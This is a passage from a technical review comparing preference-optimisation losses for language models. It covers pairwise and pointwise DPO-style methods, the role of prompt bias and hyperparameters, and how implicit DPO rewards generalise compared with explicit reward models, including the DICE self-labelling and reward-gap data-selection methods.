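| SimPO | pairwise | log-probability | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | log-odds | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | log-ratio | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | log-ratio | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | log-ratio | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
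| ASFT | pointwise | log-odds | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. The same was true of Mistral 7B in chat and of the larger Qwen model's average in mathematics. DPO and ORPO did about equally well, so the choice between log-ratios and log-odds made little difference. ORPO and ASFT use the same score but differ in how they rank, and they were 7.4 points apart on Llama 3.1 8B.

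The researchers used a permutation test to check whether such a clean split could be chance. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight methods "pairwise" and the other four "pointwise". If the labels meant nothing, the real grouping would have a 1 in 70 chance of showing the largest difference, which gives a p-value of 0.014. On Llama 3.1 8B, it did show the largest difference on all four measures (both AlpacaEval 2 win rates, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench). The test cannot produce a lower p-value, however strong the evidence is. The four results are also not independent, because they come from the same trained models.

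The classification of Cal-DPO is questionable because its loss contains an ordinary pairwise term as well as fixed targets for the implicit rewards. Leaving Cal-DPO out weakens the test only slightly, since the other seven methods still separate perfectly, which would happen by chance one time in 35.

Better evidence comes from experiments that change only the ranking type in the form of the loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the score from AlphaPO, another direct preference method, and used it in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. On the larger Qwen model, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% and the pointwise one 29.2%. With a score derived from the forward KL divergence, the averages were 28.4% and 27.5%. The forward-KL results also limit the claim that the score is secondary. The pairwise loss with that score did worse than all four pointwise methods in the table, so a bad score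 can lower the average more than the wrong type of ranking does.

### Where the difference disappears

The two types did about equally well on Reddit summaries, an easy task on which most methods won over 90% of comparisons. Chat was hard for the 3-billion-parameter model, and with that model the pairwise methods led by an average of only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 5.1 points with the larger Llama. They still led clearly on Arena-Hard with the smaller model.

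The mathematics results show the same pattern within a single model. On GSM8K, where the larger Qwen model solved most of the problems, the pairwise methods averaged 86.7% and the pointwise methods 86.4%. On the harder MATH500, the averages were 54.6% and 50.8%. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, nearly all of which were too hard for the model, the averages were 2.1% and 2.0%.

Part of this pattern comes from the percentage scale, which leaves little room for differences near 0 or 100. A difference on AIME as large in log-odds as the one on MATH500 would be only 0.3 points, so the AIME result is nearly uninformative. The scale explains less of the pattern in the chat results. The log-odds difference on the 8-billion-parameter model would correspond to about 2.6 points on the smaller one, but the researchers found only 0.5.

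### Prompt bias as an explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt bias, the average score of all the responses to a prompt. Some prompts have higher averages than others, for example because their answers are easier to predict token by token. A pairwise loss doesn't depend on this average, but a pointwise loss usually does, so pointwise training also pushes the average up or down.

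In the example with scores of 5 and 4, the pairwise gradient pushes the two scores apart with equal force, so the net push on the prompt's average is zero. The pointwise gradient hardly raises the chosen score, which is already high, but pushes the rejected one down almost at full strength, so the net push on the average is downward. The researchers argue that this uses capacity that a pairwise method can use on pairs it still ranks wrongly. A weak model can't remove the bias in the average, and a strong model on an easy task can both remove it and rank the pairs correctly, so the gap between the methods would appear only between these two extremes.

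The test used a tiny neural network with one to eight hidden units. Each prompt was a random number and had two responses of random quality. In the biased version, half of the prompts added 0.9 to the scores of both responses. Without this bias, all losses gave equal accuracy. With it, the accuracies of pairwise and pointwise losses overlapped at one hidden unit, pairwise losses were more accurate at three, and the accuracies of all losses converged above four.

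The gradient argument is sound, and the toy experiment shows that the mechanism can produce such a gap. But the experiment's design almost guarantees the gap, because the network receives each response's biased score as an input. A network trained with a pairwise loss can output that score unchanged, while one trained with a pointwise loss has to learn which prompts to correct. The researchers also matched the real tasks to network sizes after seeing the results, which makes it easy to find a size that fits.

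The measurements on the language models are more relevant. On Llama 3.1 8B, differences between prompts accounted for a larger share of the variation in scores after pairwise training than after pointwise training, as the explanation predicts. The results for the smaller model were mixed. These results don't establish that the models run out of capacity. The models trained for only one epoch, and a limited number of training steps could produce the same gap.

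ASFT may have caught up on summaries because tuning $\beta$ made its loss almost pairwise, rather than because the model had capacity to spare. It did best on that task with $\beta = 0.001$. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the sigmoids in the ASFT loss stay near one half, so its gradient becomes proportional to the difference between the chosen and rejected gradients. The pairwise gradient has the same direction, so the ASFT loss stops acting on the prompt's average.

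Prompt bias is also related to likelihood displacement. When both implicit rewards fall during DPO, their average for the prompt falls too, and Cal-DPO's fixed targets counteract this fall. If the two phenomena are the same, preventing displacement may have caused some of the loss in chat quality. Nobody has tested this directly on these models.

Pointwise losses can match pairwise ones in some settings. When *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) retrained one small ranking network with several losses, the two kinds performed about equally well. However, that network only ranks finished texts, and its labels rate how good each text is, whereas a preference pair records only which of two texts is better.

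### What other controlled studies found

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared 20 preference losses, including DPO, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. All runs started from the Instruct version and used preference pairs the model had generated for GSM8K. None of the variants significantly outperformed DPO, which agrees with the finding that tuned methods rarely beat it by much.

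The test could easily have missed real gains, though. ORPO averaged 53.9% and DPO 49.8%, but this 4.1-point lead was not significant with five runs each and a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Li also reports that for 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs of a method finished with the same training loss because a bug kept the data in the same order, so it is unclear what the variation between those runs measures.

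The two studies have different results for SimPO. It was competitive in nearly all of the tuned comparisons, but in Li's it was the only method significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points. The likely cause is Li's $\beta$ of 0.1. Meng and colleagues used 2 to 2.5, and the best value in the Qwen mathematics search was 20. If a chosen response has an average log-probability of −0.36 and a rejected one has −0.69, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives a reward gap of 0.03, far below Li's target margin of 0.5, and the pair's weight is 0.61. If the two log-probabilities were swapped, the weight would be 0.63. SimPO therefore gave almost the same weight to pairs it ranked correctly as to pairs it ranked incorrectly. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes SimPO's two coefficients as hard to set and replaces them with one.

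SimPO then came first on the 7-billion-parameter model with the same settings, scoring 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Li attributes the reversal to model size and notes that formatting also contributed. GSM8K's strict scoring rejects correct answers in the wrong format. Before any preference training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under a looser rule. Rankings on this test may therefore reflect formatting more than mathematical ability.

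*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) shows how much tuning can matter. The study kept the loss fixed and varied only DPO's learning rate and $\beta$. On a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the best settings would beat the worst in about 84.5% of chat comparisons, whereas DPO's improvement over the SFT model corresponds to a 73.3% win rate. The worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model it started from. Good settings did not transfer reliably to other model sizes or preference datasets, so giving every method the same values would not have made the comparison fair.

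Mahadik and colleagues also found that chat benchmarks and fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning favoured different settings. This matters for the eight-method study, which chose its chat settings by AlpacaEval 2 and then reported scores on the same benchmark. Choosing settings this way inflates the best scores, but it probably did not create the gap between ranking types. The gap also appeared on Arena-Hard, and on Llama 3.1 8B it remained when the researchers averaged each method's three best settings.

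Language models judged all the chat and summary results. Mahadik and colleagues compared two judges and found that they ranked DPO settings similarly for models of 1.7 billion parameters or more, with correlations of at least 0.90. The judges could still share biases, but the mathematics tests, whose answers could be checked without a judge, gave results in the same direction at 14 billion parameters.

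Gorbatovski and colleagues note that their conclusions are limited to fixed sets of preference pairs. A method that trains on fresh responses gets new information about what the policy has started to write, which could change how much the ranking type matters. They also did not test safety, where Karouzos and colleagues found large differences between methods.

### How much supervised data is enough

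Gorbatovski and colleagues ran every method in two stages, so they could vary only the SFT data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 dialogues), then applied each preference method. They also applied the methods directly to the base model.

Even small amounts of SFT improved substantially on the base model. With 5 to 10% of the data, about 10,000 to 21,000 dialogues, most methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score on AlpacaEval 2. For DPO, which scored 26.8% with all the data, the 95% threshold is about 25.5%. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* had reported that DPO gets most of the benefit of SFT with about 19,000 examples, which is in the same range.

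DPO and IPO did best with 1 to 5% of the data. Both use a reference policy, which may help when the starting model is still unsteady. At 3%, ASFT did better than ORPO and SimPO, although it was the weakest method with full data. ASFT directly trains the model to make the chosen response more likely, which could have made up for some of the missing SFT, but the other pointwise losses do something similar and did worse than ASFT.

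The researchers reused the settings that had worked best after full SFT. Tuning the settings separately for each starting model might have raised the scores of models with little or no SFT, so chat could require even less SFT than these results suggest. Other skills could require more SFT, including mathematics, where the Qwen models' SFT stage had 78,080 worked solutions and the researchers did not test how many the models needed.

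## Implicit and explicit reward models on unseen responses

DPO produces a scoring function as well as a chat model, because the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference gives every new response a score. Developers can use these scores to choose among answers, label new preference pairs or filter a dataset. These uses depend on how well the implicit reward ranks responses that were not in its training data. The natural baseline is an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs.

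### Ranking accuracy

The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of new preference pairs for which a reward gives the chosen response the higher score. Ties count as half. For $N$ pairs,

$$\text{accuracy}(r) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{w,i}) > r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{w,i}) = r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big] \Big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Only the order of the two scores matters, so the normaliser missing from the implicit reward makes no difference. Guessing gives 50%. A perfect reward can still score well below 100%, since annotators who prefer the better response three times in four will contradict it on a quarter of the pairs.

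Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) opened this question in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* by comparing the two kinds of reward. They trained each kind separately on UltraFeedback, Anthropic's dialogue data and conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models. They then tested each trained reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three training sets.

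| Starting model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

The two kinds of reward were equally good on familiar data. On the other datasets, the explicit reward had the higher average for all nine combinations of model and training set, by 1.0 to 4.9 percentage points. Lin and colleagues also ran two experiments with Gemma-2B, changing one thing at a time. In one, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news. In the other, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had a different model write the responses. The implicit reward did worse in both.

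There were exceptions when Gemma-2B learned from the Arena conversations. Its implicit reward beat the explicit one by about one point on two of the five other datasets, and by 60.1% to 56.3% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. After training on the other two datasets, the explicit reward led on RewardBench by six to seven points.

### Two nearly identical models

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of the gap. It is a puzzle because the two kinds of model are almost the same. Both use the hidden representation, or hidden embedding, in which a language model summarises a text. An explicit reward model replaces the matrix of token vectors, which normally scores every possible next token, with a single vector $u$ and applies it once, after the last token of the response:

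$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u \cdot h_{x,y}.$$

An implicit reward model keeps the language model's unembedding matrix and adds up the log-ratios of the tokens. Everything else can be the same as in an explicit reward model, including the starting model, the comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Verifying without generating

Some researchers had suggested that the implicit model has to learn a harder task. Raising a response's implicit reward means raising its probability relative to the reference model, so the implicit model would have to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them. An explicit model only has to learn to recognise them, which is often easier.

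Razin and colleagues prove that even an implicit reward model can distinguish correct from incorrect answers without being able to generate correct ones. To make every correct answer score at least $\delta$ more than every incorrect one, they multiply the reference probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The resulting policy's implicit rewards separate correct from incorrect answers by exactly $\delta$, but its total probability of giving a correct answer is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference policy's.

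With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, the new policy solves it about once in 45 million. This policy ranks every pair correctly but in practice never writes a solution. Reinforcement learning with a perfect explicit reward would not help, because the same policy also maximises the penalised objective when the reward is $\delta$ for correct answers and zero for the rest.

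Such a policy can work under the token-level view of DPO because the log-ratios can stay near zero as long as a correct ending remains extremely unlikely. They only have to change towards the end of the response, when most of the answer is available to check.

The proof shows that a good implicit verifier exists, but it doesn't show that training will find one. So Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is simple, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt described a network with such a cycle. The chosen response listed the points in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that did not.

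Both rewards ranked all the training pairs correctly. On new networks, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit reward 0.980. The policy behind the implicit reward produced no correct cycles, even for the networks in its training data.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that implicit rewards must do worse than explicit ones wherever writing a response is harder than checking one. But it is only one synthetic task with a yes-or-no answer, and the difficulty of writing could still contribute to the gap on other tasks.

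### Specific tokens or overall meaning

The explanation that Razin and colleagues favour comes from the effect of one training step on a response outside the data. Let the step use a prompt $x$ with responses $y_w$ and $y_l$, and let $y'$ be a new response to a prompt $x'$. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that the hidden representations stay fixed and that training changes only the final vector or matrix. The explicit reward then changes by

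$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(x',y') = \eta\, g\; h_{x',y'} \cdot \big( h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability of the wrong order under the current reward. The new response gains if its representation is more like that of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. The words themselves matter only through the representation, and representations of texts with similar meanings tend to be similar.

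The implicit reward changes by approximately

$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(x',y') \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[ \sum_{i,j} \rho_{ij}(y_w)\; h'_i \cdot h^{w}_j \;-\; \sum_{i,j} \rho_{ij}(y_l)\; h'_i \cdot h^{l}_j \Big].$$

This formula compares every token of the new response with every token of the two training responses. The vector $h'_i$ represents the text before the $i$-th token of the new response, and $h^w_j$ and $h^l_j$ do the same for the chosen and rejected ones. What sets it apart from the explicit formula is the coefficient $\rho$. For a training response $v$, it is

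$$\rho_{ij}(v) = \mathbb{1}[y'_i = v_j] - p_j(y'_i) - p'_i(v_j) + \sum_t p'_i(t)\, p_j(t),$$

where $p'_i$ and $p_j$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions.

Suppose that at both positions the model gives "agree" a probability of 0.6, "concur" 0.3 and "object" 0.1. The sum in the last term is then 0.46. If the chosen response has "agree" here, the coefficient for a new response with "agree" is $1 - 0.6 - 0.6 + 0.46 = 0.26$. For "concur" it is $-0.3 - 0.6 + 0.46 = -0.44$, and for "object" it is −0.24. The chosen "agree" therefore counts against its synonym "concur" more than against its opposite "object", because the model gave "concur" a higher probability.

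The terms for the rejected response can offset this effect. They cancel it exactly if all responses are one token long, because the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same prompt. Every token absent from the training data then receives the same change in reward, whatever it means, so training on "Yes" over "No" can't raise the reward of "Sure" relative to "Never". Razin and colleagues prove that the accuracy of an implicit reward on these tokens stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts.

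An explicit reward can do better in the same situation. Suppose the representations of the prompt followed by each response are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No", (0.8, 0.6) for "Sure" and (−0.8, 0.6) for "Never". The representations of the trained pair, "Yes" and "No", differ by (2, 0), so the reward changes in proportion to 1.6 for "Sure" and −1.6 for "Never". This result depends on the representations having a useful structure, which they normally get from pretraining.

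In longer responses, the tokens no longer all follow the same text, so the offset is not exact and a paraphrase's implicit reward can move in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and always marked the agreeing ones as chosen. After training, both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit reward models still had an accuracy of 1, while the accuracy of the implicit ones fell to about 0.02.

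An accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing, and means that the implicit rewards ranked the paraphrased disagreement higher almost every time. The setting is extreme, since eight fixed texts are easy to memorise and ordinary preference data contain many ways of saying the same thing. But the researchers trained all the parameters, so the effect does not depend on assuming fixed representations. It was also about equally strong in all four models, two of which were base models without supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

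### Paraphrase, translation and a change of domain

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, using six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. They also tested the reward models on mathematics and code, which differ from the training data in subject. Separately, they trained the same six models on RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions. The table shows average accuracies in percent.

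| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

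With UltraFeedback, the implicit rewards were less accurate than the explicit ones on reworded responses, as the theory predicts. But they were already less accurate on the original test pairs, and rewording lowered their accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit rewards. Razin and colleagues explain the gap on the original pairs by treating ordinary test pairs as a mild case of rewording, since they resemble the training pairs in content but use different words. That is plausible, although Lin and colleagues found no such gap on familiar data. Differences in models and training settings could account for part of the disagreement.

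The fifth row is the most striking evidence that implicit rewards depend on tokens. They had learned to rank RewardMATH's solutions almost perfectly, but did little better than guessing on the mathematics pairs from RewardBench. The explicit rewards did slightly better on those pairs than on their own test set. However, the RewardBench pairs are not rewordings of RewardMATH, so they may differ from the training data in more than their tokens.

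The implicit rewards were almost ten points better on mathematics and code after training on UltraFeedback, so "explicit rewards generalise better" is too broad a summary. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this result and leave it to later work. Both kinds of reward were close to guessing in the last row, so it is little evidence either way.

The researchers also tested whether two smaller differences between the models accounted for the gap, and neither did. An implicit reward uses representations from the middle of the response, so they trained explicit rewards that did the same. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference's log-probability, so they trained implicit rewards with no reference. A third kind of model, which scores a response by the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the response is good, behaved like an explicit reward. Token probabilities are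 evidently adequate as scores when they come from a judgement of the text rather than from the text itself.

Accuracy also does not measure the size of the score differences, which matters in reinforcement learning because nearly equal scores give the policy little to learn from. After adjusting for scale, Razin and colleagues found larger differences with explicit rewards in every row of the table. This was true even for mathematics and code after training on UltraFeedback, where the explicit rewards were wrong more often, so a large difference there was not a sign of reliability.

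### When the two routes lead to different policies

A policy trained with DPO is the best one for its own implicit reward, and the classic pipeline, if it optimises perfectly, finds the best policy for its explicit reward. Shi and colleagues conclude that whichever method has the better reward produces the better policy. They tested their theory in small experiments with GPT-2-large and a dataset of safety preferences.

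To compare the rewards themselves, the researchers trained explicit reward models and DPO models on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. Both fitted at least 85% of the training pairs, but the explicit rewards did better than the implicit ones on unseen responses as the data became scarcer. This fits their argument that a policy has more to learn than a reward model, since its score for an early token has to include the value of whatever the reference model might write next.

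Other experiments deliberately limited the policy, the reward model, or both, and compared the pipeline with online DPO, which samples new pairs from the current policy and labels them with the true preferences. The pipeline did better when it had a perfect reward model and the first half of the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO did better when training covered the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model. It also did better when both were limited, although the theory allows either result in that case, and the reward model was especially weak.

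Swamy and colleagues studied the more common case in which both models have the same architecture and learn from the same comparisons. The reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons lack, so it is not obvious why training one separately would help. They trained the policy with DPO both offline and online, so the choice of optimiser can't explain a difference in results. In the offline route, Pythia models learned to summarise Reddit posts directly from human comparisons. In the online route, an explicit reward model trained on those comparisons ranked 25 new summaries per post, and the policy learned from the best and the worst of them.

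The online route won by 10 to 12 points, and its lead stayed roughly constant with smaller fractions of the data. The reward model could even improve a policy already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online route barely improved its results, which counts against the idea that it wins because more samples make optimisation easier.

The explicit rewards were also the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by implicit rewards without a reference and then ordinary DPO rewards. The order was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of many summaries. So the reference contributed to the gap here, unlike in the tests by Razin and colleagues, but it did not explain all of it.

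Swamy and colleagues argue that online methods do better because judging a summary is easier than writing one. If so, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, which they tested in two ways. First, they shortened the summaries to two words, which makes writing easy, and the reward model then improved the offline policy by only about one point. Second, they replaced human-like preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary matches the words and word order of a particular human-written summary. A model must know the human-written summary to judge by ROUGE-L, so it could simply write that summary. In this test, the reward model brought no improvement.

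Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may explain why the policies differ, but not why the rewards differ in accuracy. They suggest that dependence on tokens may also explain DPO's weaker policies. The two-word result is some evidence against this, because their own theorem predicts problems even for one-word responses. It is not decisive, since two-word summaries have a small vocabulary and most of the words in new summaries may already have appeared in training. Both effects could well occur in ordinary summaries.

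### Labelling new pairs with the implicit reward

Even an imperfect implicit reward costs nothing extra once DPO is complete. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use it to continue training without new labels from people or other models. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has been through SFT and DPO. It samples 16 responses to each prompt and scores them by

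$$r(x,y) = \hat r_\theta(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|,$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is DPO's implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the model to its reference, and $|y|$ is here the number of characters. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with the current model as the new reference. In the second round, the score compares the model with its own predecessor, so the SFT model no longer plays a direct part in the reward.

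Without the length penalty, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to bring this difference close to zero. They also replaced half of the new pairs with pairs from the original dataset, to keep the model from drifting too far by training on its own judgements. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the released Zephyr model and for a Llama-3-8B model trained by the same recipe.

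| Training after the first DPO run | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama, round 1 | Llama, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.4 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| The model judges its own answers when prompted | 15.4 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| DICE | 19.0 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 27.6 |

Zephyr started at 12.7 and Llama at 18.2, so two rounds of DICE added 8.0 and 9.4 points. Chen and colleagues chose $\beta$ for each method by its AlpacaEval 2 score, which inflates these figures somewhat. But scores on Arena-Hard rose too, from 10.2 to 18.5 for Zephyr and from 22.3 to 39.1 for Llama.

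Lin and colleagues had much less success with the same idea. They ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B, labelling the new pairs with either kind of reward. The explicit reward raised the win rate from 10.1% to 13.9%, and the implicit one raised it only to 11.1%. Length may explain much of the difference between the studies. When Chen and colleagues left out both the length penalty and the original pairs, Zephyr gained only 0.6 points in the first round. It gained 6.2 with the penalty alone and 6.3 with both. The prompts could also matter, since DICE reused prompts from UltraFeedback, on which its reward had been trained, whereas Lin and colleagues used new ones.

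Chen and colleagues also report that the implicit reward was better than explicit reward models at judging the model's own responses. On 500 pairs, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons and 65.6% for a public one trained on 555,000 comparisons. This seems to contradict the other studies, but the pairs came from the dataset built by DICE, which used the implicit reward with a length penalty to select the best and worst of 16 responses. A reward model is more likely to rank two responses correctly when it scores them far apart, and only the implicit reward was used to select the pairs.

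DICE can reinforce its own mistakes. If a response gets the higher implicit reward for a bad reason, such as its phrasing, it becomes the chosen response and training makes that phrasing more likely. The labels also leave out uncertainty. A reward gap of 0.5 implies that the better response would win only 62% of the time, but the new dataset simply marks it as the winner. Chen and colleagues warn that training can collapse if the first DPO run produces a poor reward, and they saw no steady improvement beyond three rounds. The pairs from the original dataset limit these errors because they are the only part of the training that contains outside judgements.

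### Selecting pairs by their reward gap

An implicit reward can also help a developer choose among labeled pairs. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, score every pair in a dataset with an existing DPO model and its reference model. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and train a different model on those.

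The justification for selecting pairs with a small implicit reward gap is that a pair's weight in DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap grows, so the model should learn more from these pairs. But the gap comes from the model used to select the data, not the model trained on them. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight for the new model. The argument works only if the pairs with a small gap under the first model also have a small gap under the new one as it trains.

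Qi and colleagues rank the gaps by signed value rather than absolute size, so the pairs with the smallest gaps, which they select first, are those for which the implicit reward most strongly contradicts the label. If it contradicts at least a tenth of the labels in a dataset, it contradicts the label of every selected pair. Some of these pairs will be hard examples with correct labels, and others will be labelling errors.

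The results were still slightly better than with a random tenth. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO. The model scored 2.6 after SFT alone.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | 10% with the smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (Reddit answers) | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
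| RLHFlow | 18.7 | 18.6 | 19.9 |

On each dataset, training on selected pairs scored about one point higher than training on randomly chosen ones. That difference is no more than the sampling error of a single score on 805 prompts, although selection scored higher in all four comparisons. Most of the reduction in data is possible because DPO needs few pairs for this benchmark. A random tenth of the pairs did nearly as well as the full dataset, and did better on Skywork.

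Explicit reward models trained on the selected pairs did less well. On three of the four datasets, training on all pairs gave a higher overall RewardBench score. On Skywork, reasoning accuracy was 83.5% with all pairs, 61.4% with the selected tenth, and 63.4% with a random tenth. Qi and colleagues write that their selection beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but in the RewardBench scores they print, it did so in only 11 of 20 comparisons.

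DICE trains on the pairs with the largest gaps and this method on those with the smallest, which their different uses of the implicit reward help explain. In DICE the implicit reward supplies the label, and a large gap makes that label more trustworthy. In data selection the label comes from elsewhere, and a disagreement between the label and the implicit reward may indicate something the reward has not learned. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a biased reward will pass its bias on to the selected data. However, a wrong score in data selection affects only which labels the new model sees, while in DICE it produces a wrong label.
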